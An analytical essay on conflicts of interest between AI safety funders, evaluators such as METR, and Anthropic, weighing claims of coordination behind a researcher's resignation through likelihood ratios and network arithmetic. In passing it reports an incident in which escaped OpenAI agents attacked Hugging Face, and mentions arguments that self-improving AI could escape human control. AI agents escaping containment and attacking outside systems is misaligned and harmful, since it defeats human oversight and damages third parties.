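OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so the grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares. It did give Karnofsky, who co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky to work on safety.

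Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021 and included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt. At least three of the five funders in Weiss-Blatt's latest total therefore have a main donor who was among Anthropic's first investors. FTX later invested $500 million. According to Fortune, the sale of that stake brought in $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

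Muehlhauser's and Matheny's positions have ended, but they created the clearest conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, so he owed a duty to one AI company while helping to choose which think tanks would advise Washington on rules for all of them. Matheny was a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses Anthropic directors, when his staff at RAND sent the White House drafts for the October 2023 executive order. The order's reporting rules were a burden on Anthropic, so the overlap doesn't show that Matheny favoured the company, but he should not have held both roles. He gave up the trusteeship two months after the order.

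A map that still shows Matheny on the trust is out of date. Kahn (2026) reported the newest appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Stubbs has no obvious connection to the safety funders. But the trust added Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, in June 2025, so its links with think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded did not end with Matheny.

### Bass's feedback loop

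Bass published his thread on September 14, 2026, the day Trump called the danger of AI a hoax. He described it as an audit of Anthropic's finances and called for a congressional investigation. His argument has five steps:

1. Good Ventures owns Anthropic shares that were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.
2. Good Ventures funds METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, as well as Tarbell and many other organisations.
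3. These organisations therefore need Anthropic to succeed.
4. The alarm they spread makes Anthropic more valuable, because it advertises the power of its models and prepares the public for regulation that would protect the company.
5. METR therefore cannot judge Anthropic independently.

Bass's theory explains something that Sacks's version left out, namely what the donors would gain. Like Eisenhower's warning, it doesn't require a conspiracy.

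### Who owns the shares

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article of November 19 that confirms part of this. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, would not name the nonprofit, but Bass says it was the Good Ventures Foundation.

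Two published summaries of the foundation's tax returns don't settle the matter, because neither lists its investments. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* ends in June 2024, before the transfer, when the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which compiles data from a later return, shows a figure of $10.1 billion that appears to be total assets. The full return for the year to June 2025 should list the investments, because private foundations must attach a schedule of what they own.

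Bass's numbers are plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November, and $7.7 billion is roughly 0.5% of that, a believable stake for someone who invested in 2021. Bass also says that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. If the foundation's other assets had stayed at $7.94 billion, the shares would make up just under half.

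If the stake is in a charitable foundation, Moskovitz and Tuna cannot take the gains for themselves. They may still want the foundation to have more to give away, and control over billions of dollars in grants is a kind of power. But these are weaker motives than personal profit.

The transfer did not happen until early 2025, so Moskovitz stood to profit personally from Anthropic from 2021 until then, including the whole period that Politico investigated. The Times reports that he had also been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board.

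### Do METR and Tarbell depend on the shares?

Tarbell depends on Coefficient Giving, which has provided most of its funding. It is less clear whether METR does. Bass states that the foundation's money supports METR, but his main post gives no date or amount for any grant and refers readers to a separate post for the evidence. None of the roughly 50 recent grants that Kindora displays went to METR, but this is weak evidence that the foundation doesn't fund it, since none went to Tarbell either.

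METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy. It has also had large donors of its own, and in 2024 it announced about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists convened by the conference organisation TED. To show dependence, Bass would have to give the share of METR's current budget that comes from Good Ventures or organisations it funds.

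METR discloses a more direct tie to the companies on its website. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and they have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for model use. Bass's statement that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong if it means that Anthropic pays METR's staff through the foundation, but the tokens are worth money. The access matters more, because METR cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic that is independent of Good Ventures' investment.

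It has the same reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's competitors, which would be unlikely to give an evaluator access to their models if they believed it was working for Anthropic.

Bass also claims that the whole network would be crippled or die if Anthropic died. This is wrong at 2024 levels of spending, because the $7.94 billion that the foundation held before the transfer would have covered 21 years of charitable payments at that year's rate of $377 million, even without investment returns. His claim is stronger for 2026, because Coefficient Giving was heading for grants of at least $2 billion a year. At that rate, the same $7.94 billion would last about four years unless Moskovitz and Tuna or other donors added to it. The foundation received $801 million in new contributions in the year to June 2024 and $1.9 billion the year before, according to ProPublica. The rise in Anthropic's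 value may well account for some of the recent growth in grants.

An organisation that relies on the foundation still has very little financial reason to protect Anthropic's share price. Suppose METR published a report so damaging that Anthropic lost 1% of its value:

- A $7.7 billion stake would lose $77 million.
- American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so the foundation's annual budget might fall by $3.9 million.
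- If METR received 1% of the foundation's grants, which is a generous assumption, its own loss would be about $39,000 a year.

METR would lose far more if it annoyed the people who approve its grants, or if Anthropic cut off its access. Friendship could also make an evaluator lenient, even with no money involved. Bass mentions in passing that people "just shuffle between organizations", which may threaten METR's independence more than the shares do.

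### Does alarm make Anthropic more valuable?

The loop works only if grants for publicity raise the company's share price enough to repay the foundation. A foundation that owns 0.5% of Anthropic gains 50 cents for every $100 added to the company's value, so a $1 million campaign would have to add $200 million before the foundation recovered its money. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, that is an increase of about 0.013%, which is too small to rule out on arithmetic alone and too small to detect.

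It is also unclear whether alarm raises or lowers Anthropic's value. Customers may reason that a dangerous model must be a capable one, and investors may hope for rules that keep out competitors. But frightened voters may demand a halt to training, strict liability for accidents or long delays before each release, all of which would hurt the company. Bass himself predicts that Anthropic will spread hysteria until American AI slows down and China wins, which would presumably lower Anthropic's share price and end the loop.

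Anthropic's value and public alarm rose together in 2026, but the company was also selling much more capable models by then. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the proceeds of the November listing at a record $81.3 billion, with another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Two months of loud warnings had evidently not deterred investors, who may have paid more because of the warnings or simply ignored them.

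Better evidence is now possible because Anthropic's shares have had a public price since November 19. An analyst could check whether they rise relative to other technology companies' shares on days when prominent warnings appear. If they tended to, Bass would have some evidence for the least supported step in his argument.

### Criticism of Anthropic by METR and the Center for AI Safety

In October 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered METR's questions about the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports. In November, two weeks or less before the listing, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. METR would probably have gone easier on Anthropic if it could not risk hurting the company.

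The finding is evidence against the idea that METR shields Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against Bass's other idea, that the network sells alarm, because a report that AI is improving faster than Anthropic had admitted is alarming and makes the company's technology sound impressive. A finding that Anthropic's models were weaker than advertised, or that their dangers were exaggerated, would be stronger evidence against it.

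METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows that Anthropic does have power over what METR publishes. The company gave METR internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their work. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see. Anthropic had announced in October that it could not veto the reports of METR staff working inside the company but could require narrow redactions.

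On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the Center used the statement to accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center's organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute funds safety work, and Pinker, who had criticised spending on AI risk.

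Grantexec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists two grants to the Center for general support, of $5.16 million and $4.03 million. So an organisation that owed much of its existence to the foundation was attacking the company whose shares, on Bass's account, provided much of the foundation's wealth. The attack came when it could have done the most damage to the share price. If the Center no longer expects money from Good Ventures, its behaviour is weaker evidence about organisations that do. Even so, the attack is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the network cannot allow Anthropic to fail.

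Moskovitz also criticised the company on the day it listed. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He had little to lose by saying this, since he had already given the shares away and the price of the new shares had been fixed, but it would be an odd thing to say if his foundation needed Anthropic to grow as fast as possible.

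One could still reconcile all of this with Bass's theory by arguing that attacks on Anthropic add to the alarm and so raise the company's value, but then neither praise nor criticism from METR could be evidence against the theory.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Bass expects the alarm to end in regulatory capture. Raji had already objected in Politico's article that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Levine's denial of "pecuniary interests" does not answer her objection, because licensing could have that effect even if none of its supporters had money at stake. His denial was also harder to accept in 2023 than it would be now, because Moskovitz still owned his Anthropic shares personally and Muehlhauser was still on the company's board.

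The effect of licensing depends on the details of the law. If complying costs every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with a budget of $50 million loses a fifth of it, while a company that spends $10 billion loses a thousandth. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring a licence only for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The start-up then pays nothing until it tries to train such a model. This protects small developers that are content to stay small, but still hinders any that want to catch up with the leaders.

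The obstacle that licensing creates may be justified if the largest models are as dangerous as its supporters think. Nuclear power stations also need licences, and few people object that this favours companies able to run one safely. Much of the disagreement about licensing therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

Anthropic's lobbying gives Raji's worry some support. In October 2026, a draft AI bill that the company had written leaked. Mowshowitz described it as a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A single federal law that displaces stricter state laws benefits an AI company whether or not the company believes AI is dangerous.

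But Mowshowitz has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Bass's theory would predict that he sides with Anthropic. His criticism suggests that the company wants rules it can tolerate and that people who share its fears don't automatically accept them.

### The charge that the movement is too gentle

Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same ties, arguing that closeness to AI companies has made the movement less willing to oppose them. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to these companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers on the day of Anthropic's listing.

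Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) focuses more on where the grants go. It reports that Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. (Coefficient Giving says it directed more than $1 billion that year, so the database Jacobin used probably omits some grants.) The article argues that the AI money mainly supports a small, self-selecting community of researchers and activists through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

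Jacobin also argues that much technical safety research helps the companies. For example, training models on human feedback was meant to make them follow people's intentions, but it also made them much better products. On this view, a safety grant can act as a subsidy to Anthropic and OpenAI even if the donor owns no shares and sincerely wants both companies to slow down.

How much this matters depends on whether the companies would have done the research anyway. They have strong commercial reasons to make their models obey instructions, so a grant for this work may add little safety and save them some money. They have less reason to look for evidence that their models are too dangerous to sell. Grants for independent testing are therefore harder to call a subsidy, although testers can also find faults that the company then fixes.

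Jacobin's claim that AI safety is no longer neglected is less convincing. The magazine calls Anthropic a leading AI safety organisation and cites the company's $1.5 trillion valuation as though all of it were money for safety. But most of that value comes from what investors expect Anthropic to earn by selling AI.

Staff moves from the funder to the company give some support to the charge that the funder treats the company gently. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, an Open Philanthropy employee explained their decision to join Anthropic, and readers argued about whether employees who judge risk should own shares. One commenter wanted people who evaluate the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not to stand to lose a large sum if their findings suggested that further training or release was unsafe. An Anthropic employee who owned shares replied that the shares did not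 affect their decisions much, and that the good the money could do was worth the risk.

The employee may be right, but people are poor judges of their own bias. The reply shows how a charitable motive can make a conflict of interest easier to accept. Someone who plans to save lives with the money has a moral reason to want the shares to rise, and may feel less uneasy about being influenced by it than someone who plans to buy a yacht.

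The conduct of METR, Moskovitz and the Center for AI Safety counts against this charge as well as Bass's. But the grantees that have spoken out may not be typical, and a count of public criticisms misses any that organisations chose not to publish. It would help to know whether the same organisations criticise OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic for similar behaviour. Even a clear difference might have another cause, since the Times reports that Moskovitz donated to OpenAI early on and then fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business.

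### Expected gifts from Anthropic's shareholders

The listing makes both charges more serious, because many of the next large donors to AI safety may be people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed. He put that at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Only part would go to AI safety, but a twentieth would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026.

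Stan concludes, much as Bass does, that independent scrutiny of AI companies is starting to depend on what those companies are worth. This is more convincing as a forecast than Bass's account is as a description of the present. Good Ventures had billions of dollars before its Anthropic shares rose sharply in value. An evaluator funded mainly by Anthropic employees would have no such reserve, and its donors would be colleagues of the people it was evaluating.

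Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that, subject to stockholder approval, the company would commit 5% of its shares to its own charitable fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the initial 5% would be worth $75 billion at that value. Growth to $2.25 trillion could more than double the fund, to 7% of the shares, worth $157.5 billion. Anyone hoping for a grant from the fund would therefore have more reason than an ordinary shareholder to want the company to grow.

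Anthropic owns the fund outright. It says that none of the shares in the fund will pay for lobbying or political donations, but that large gifts to nonprofits are possible. If the fund paid for an organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models, Bass's remark about the payroll would be almost literally true.

People with different views of the movement worry about the expected gifts. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects the listing to send billions of dollars to effective altruism. Torres assumes that the donors will all give in the same way. Anthropic's own examples for its fund include help for workers who lose out because of AI, which differs from the movement's usual causes.

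Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reports in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that possible recipients remember the collapse of FTX. Anthropic sells real products and is not accused of fraud, but a charity that relies on gifts of a single stock can still be in trouble if the price halves.

Shareholders bear some of the cost of Anthropic's charitable giving. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reports a large non-cash expense for it in figures that the company showed prospective investors. They might accept the expense because the giving helps the company recruit idealistic staff or improves its reputation. Still, the expense counts against the view that the company's philanthropy exists only to raise its share price.

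An evaluator could limit the conflict with a cap like GiveWell's on money from the employees and founders of any company it tests. If it accepts shares, it acquires the conflict itself unless it sells them on arrival. Donors can also sell their shares first and give cash, so that this part of their wealth no longer depends on Anthropic's share price. However, Transformer reports that many of Anthropic's employees think the company is worth more than its valuation, and that would-be buyers have struggled to find anyone willing to sell.

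## When shared funders and past jobs are taken as proof of coordination

Jacob Coxon does not fit Bass's theory that alarm pays by raising the value of Anthropic shares. Pearl (2026) reported in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that Coxon told Axios he had left the company before any of his shares vested, so he kept none of them. Critics who suspected a plan behind his resignation instead pointed to a scholarship, former employers, an old conference talk and shared donors in his past and the pasts of people who had helped with an open letter six weeks earlier. Most of these ties are real, but AI safety is a small field, and people in it who have never planned anything together often have similar ties.

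### The resignation and the maps that followed

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the thread drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". By September 17, a headline in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who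 Quit Anthropic* (2026) called Coxon the face of AI safety.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, published the first detailed map of Coxon's past a week after the resignation. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) lists two ties from before Coxon worked on large models. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures. That amount comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

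Two wider maps followed. On September 21 the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against censorship, said AI safety grew out of the effort to police social media. On October 29 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026). It makes the strongest claim of the three, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

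### The ties behind "Pacing the Frontier"

Wang argues that the network exploited three events: an attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, which the two companies disclosed on July 21; the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28; and Coxon's resignation. About 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed the letter, which asked the government to slow the automated development of AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it "organizational support". Most of the ties Wang lists concern Encode's funders and Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler.

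| Tie | What it shows | Weight as evidence of a shared plan |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight and Encode supported the letter | Both helped to organise it | Conclusive for the letter, slight for anything else |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | A safety funder pays for some of Encode's work | Slight |
| Coefficient Giving supplies most of the funding of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Hedley advises | Hedley also works with one of its grantees | Very slight |
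| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025 | Hedley recently worked for an adviser to safety donors | Slight |
| Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | Adler had an employer whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist | Almost none |
| Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 | Hedley was interested in the movement ten years ago | Almost none |
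| Hedley has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 | The same | Almost none |
| Adler gave to a political committee financed largely with Anthropic's money | Adler and Anthropic both wanted the committee to succeed | Slight |

The first tie does prove coordination, because someone had to write the open letter and circulate it to collect 1,300 signatures. But the organisers openly named both nonprofits, and Wang is alleging something larger. To show premeditation, he would need records from before July 21, such as an early draft of the letter. One may well exist, because a week is a short time to agree on a text and collect signatures at several competing companies. Such a draft would show that the organisers wanted a slowdown before the agents escaped, which is unsurprising for people who run AI safety nonprofits. It would not connect them to a resignation in September.

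The funding ties are current and easy to check, but they do not show that Encode depends on the Survival and Flourishing Fund or that the fund had any part in the letter. The Forecasting Research Institute is not one of the letter's two named supporters, so Coefficient Giving's grants to it are not evidence of who organised the signatures.

The article also notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Hedley became a director at Longview in 2024, more than a year after the fund collapsed, so mentioning the money only associates him with a convicted fraudster.

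In April, Adler donated to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its money from Public First, a group whose main funder is Anthropic. But two donors can give to the same committee without ever having spoken to each other, and the letter asked the government to slow down Anthropic along with its competitors. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological and economic progress, so it seems an unlikely place to train people who want less of either.

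Hedley and Adler had also both worked at OpenAI, which probably explains more than any shared employer in the table. Working there would have given them contacts and some credibility among the people who signed.

Wang also mentions two congressmen, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills on July 23, two days after the disclosure. Anthropic is the second-largest source of Lieu's campaign money for 2025–26 and the largest source of Obernolte's. Lieu said he acted because of the escape. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one, so he evidently wanted such a law before the agents escaped. The donations might help explain why, but they would be evidence of a company's political strategy, not of a plan among effective altruists.

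### How far a shared funder should raise suspicion

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, and a high ratio means it strongly supports the claim.

Suppose a fictional funder, the Alder Foundation, funds 60 of the 100 groups in a field, including the Harbour Institute. In the same week, Harbour and another group, the Beacon Project, publish reports that recommend licensing. A critic thinks there is a 10% chance that the two groups coordinated, then discovers that Alder funds both.

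If two groups have not coordinated, the chance that Alder funds both is about 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Coordinated groups are more likely to share a funder, so suppose that Alder funds both groups in 80% of coordinated pairs. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.2. The critic converts the original 10% to odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies the first number by 2.2. The new odds are 2.2 to 9, a probability of 2.2 ÷ 11.2, or about 20%. Finding the shared funder has doubled the probability of coordination, but the odds are still about four to one against it.

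Suppose the critic had instead obtained a message from Beacon's director to Harbour's: "Hold your report until Tuesday so that they come out together." Groups that are not coordinating would seldom write this, so the likelihood ratio might be 50. The odds of coordination would then be 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. Adding the shared funder would raise it to about 93%.

These percentages are made up, but they show why the same tie can be strong evidence in one field and weak in another. If Alder funded only ten of the 100 groups, about 1% of uncoordinated pairs would share it as a funder. Even if only 20% of coordinated pairs did, the tie would be 20 times as likely among them, and the critic's 10% probability of coordination would rise to 69%. AI safety is much closer to the case with 60 grantees. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half the money in Weiss-Blatt's latest total, so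 receiving its grants does little to distinguish two AI safety groups from most others in the field.

A long list of ties can be little more evidence of coordination than a single tie, because ties in a small field are rarely independent. Three independent ties with a ratio of 2.2 each would raise the probability from 10% to 55%. But suppose that 70% of the uncoordinated pairs with a shared funder also have staff who attend the same conferences, compared with 80% of the coordinated pairs. Once the critic knows about the funder, the conferences have a ratio of only 1.14 and raise the probability from 20% to 22%. Hedley's forum account, conference talk and job at Longview overlap in this way. All three are to be expected of someone who has been involved in effective altruism for ten years, so together they are little more evidence than any one of them alone.

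### How chains of ties reach nearly everyone

Maps also link separate ties into chains. Getting from the letter to Bankman-Fried takes five ties: the letter to Guidelight, Guidelight to Hedley, Hedley to Longview, Longview to the FTX Future Fund, and the fund to its donor. Each tie is accurate, but the chain is almost worthless as evidence of coordination.

The reason is arithmetic. Suppose that each of the 100 groups has ties to eight others and that the ties fall at random. Starting from Harbour, a mapper reaches:

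- eight groups with one tie
- about 53 with two ties or fewer
- about 98 with three or fewer, which is all but one of the other 99

In real life, an organisation's partners tend to be one another's partners too, so each added tie in a chain reaches fewer new organisations. A large funder has the opposite effect. Alder's 60 grantees form 1,770 pairs, each linked by two ties through Alder alone. That is 36% of the field's 4,950 possible pairs, the same share as before. Once chains of three ties are allowed, a mapper can connect almost any two organisations, including two that oppose each other.

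The critics also have ties to the safety movement. Goertzel's article criticises MIRI, the most radical of the well-known safety groups, but he was once its director of research, when it was called the Singularity Institute. Wang's investigation appeared in the Stanford Review, which was co-founded by Peter Thiel, one of MIRI's most important early donors. It would be absurd to conclude from these ties that Goertzel or the newspaper is secretly working for MIRI.

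### People who already agreed

Ties and similar opinions often occur together because the opinions came first. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to associate homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (2001), by Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook, documents it in friendship, marriage, work and much else. People who fear AI tend to read the same forums, go to the same conferences and apply for the same jobs.

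Funders can also make groups look coordinated by choosing grantees who already agree with them. Suppose that 60 of 100 groups favoured licensing before a foundation called Alder existed. Alder also favours licensing, and it funds 54 of those 60 groups and six of the other 40. A map would then show that 90% of Alder's grantees want licensing, compared with 15% of the groups it does not fund. It would look as if Alder had given its grantees their opinions, even though nobody in the example has changed their mind or spoken to another grantee.

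Selection of this kind can do harm. Alder's favourites can hire staff and publish reports while their opponents struggle, so the public may hear far more from one side. Open Philanthropy's choice of like-minded directors probably had some effect of this kind in Washington. But this complaint is about which views get money, and it is fair even if the grantees never coordinate.

Dates can help distinguish selection from persuasion, since a grant cannot have caused an opinion its recipient already held. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), Coxon was still at school when he came across the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. That was years before the reported scholarship, so Good Ventures may have supported someone who was already worried. Hedley's forum account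 and conference talk also came long before the job at Longview. Wang offers them as signs of coordination, but they fit at least as well with someone who holds certain beliefs for a decade and then takes jobs that suit those beliefs.

Goertzel's account holds up better here than Wang's because he makes a different claim. He disputes the popular story that a programmer looked at his own work one day and became frightened. Coxon, he argues, already had his fears when he took the job, and this was "not how he presented himself". The book supports Goertzel on this point. Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence of something alarming inside OpenAI and Anthropic than it would be if he had been a sceptic until he saw what they were building. He was probably worried when he arrived, although he may have seen things there that made him more worried.

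Goertzel also suggests that Coxon joined the companies to change them from inside, as the career advisers at 80,000 Hours had urged idealistic young people to do. That advice was public and reached many readers, so it is weak evidence that Coxon was following it. He also worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, a strange choice for someone sent to slow the companies down. A former colleague, Will DePue, described him to the Wall Street Journal as a "normal researcher" who saw the risks much as his peers did.

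### Who was booking the interviews?

The best evidence of planning concerns publicity rather than grants. In a post on X on September 24, Pirate Wires announced a report about Coxon's publicity. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the conservative forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation, but unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking his interviews. One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, added that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, at times that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

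One of the two allegations, if true, would be much stronger evidence of coordination than the other. A person whose posts have just reached tens of millions of people will need help with media requests, and a firm that already works with his allies is an obvious choice. Bookings made after September 8 would therefore show little about how the resignation came about. But if DEY. arranged Soares's interviews beforehand because it knew what Coxon was about to do, somebody had told the firm, and at least part of the publicity was planned. That would be the same sort of evidence as the message from Beacon's director.

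This evidence is still weaker than that message because it comes from one anonymous source through a hostile outlet. Soares also gives many interviews, so some could have overlapped with the resignation by chance. The firm's contract with Coxon, or the emails in which it offered Soares to producers, would settle the matter if they were dated before September 8.

*One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) gives a rival explanation for the thread's success. Researchers had been quitting over safety for years with little public notice. By September the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made far more people anxious about AI, and Coxon "stumbled into" a ready audience. Lambert offers no evidence about Coxon's state of mind, so he can't rule out a plan. But the view counts support his account of the audience. Leike was far better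 known than Coxon when he left OpenAI, and his announcement got about 6 million views. If the movement's publicists could produce 169 million views at will, they would presumably have done it before 2026.

A plan is also compatible with sincerity, since people who believe that a disaster is coming have good reason to choose their moment, prepare what they will say and hire someone who knows the producers. Frances Haugen had lawyers and a public relations firm when she accused Facebook of harming its users in 2021, and she had given thousands of internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. The preparation helped her reach a large audience but had no bearing on whether the documents were genuine. Coxon told Time that he hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of what AI will do to the world, so he has hardly hidden that he wants to influence the public.

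The timing of Coxon's departure is some evidence that he meant what he said. Goertzel reports that Coxon left two months before his equity vested. If Coxon had been acting purely for personal gain, he could have waited until November, when Anthropic's listing would also have made the shares easy to sell. Even Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

The denial is a bigger problem for Coxon than the planning. If he had already hired DEY. when he said he was working with nobody, he misled the public about his own campaign, and there would be less reason to trust him on other matters. If he hired the firm afterwards, he told the truth. Pirate Wires treats the denial and the bookings as contradictory, but they conflict only if they refer to the same time.

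### When a speaker's connections matter

Funding maps can lead readers into two mistakes that philosophers call guilt by association and the genetic fallacy. Guilt by association means discrediting a person or claim through an irrelevant link to someone else. Douglas Walton's *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) treats it as one kind of attack on the person making an argument. The genetic fallacy means judging a belief true or false by how people came to hold it. The name is usually traced to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. In a standard example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but other chemists could test the structure, and it held up.

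Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) uses guilt by association several times. It objects that the head of METR has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR measures AI models correctly. It also notes that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. By September 2026 Trump was calling the danger of AI a hoax, so a reader could as easily infer from that funding that RAND was under pressure to play the danger down.

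The foundation makes one bad argument and one better one about Aviv Ovadya, who has advised OpenAI on public participation in setting rules for AI. It reports that Ovadya was once a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which created a dashboard that wrongly labelled Americans as Russian bots. Unless Ovadya worked on the dashboard, this is guilt by association. The better argument is based on Ovadya's own work on a closely related subject. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of ways to restrict Donald Trump's account, such as delaying his posts by seven days or making readers answer comprehension questions before they could see some of them. People who dislike these proposals have a good reason to examine his recommendations for AI closely, though they would still have to read them before rejecting them.

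Walton did not think that every attack on a speaker is a fallacy. Lawyers have good reason to question witnesses about their interests, because a jury cannot see for itself what happened. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) similarly includes experts' interests and biases among the things a layperson can reasonably consider. A speaker's connections therefore matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word, and least when they can examine the argument or experiment themselves.

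Coxon's case involves both testimony and argument. His claim that executives fear AI more in private than they admit in public is testimony. An outsider cannot check it directly, so his old beliefs and his plans for a career in advocacy are relevant, as is any false statement about DEY. Bostrom and others have set out in print the argument that a self-improving AI could escape human control, so a critic can look for a faulty step without knowing who paid for Coxon's studies. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident before Coxon resigned, and against its own commercial interest, so the evidence for it does not depend on his word either.

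Most readers can't check a technical experiment, even when every detail is public. They rely on someone competent to check it for them, so that person's interests matter. A safety result is more convincing if a laboratory that hoped to refute it has replicated it. When a company withholds the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, even specialists have to rely on testimony, so METR's connections deserve the scrutiny that critics want to give them.

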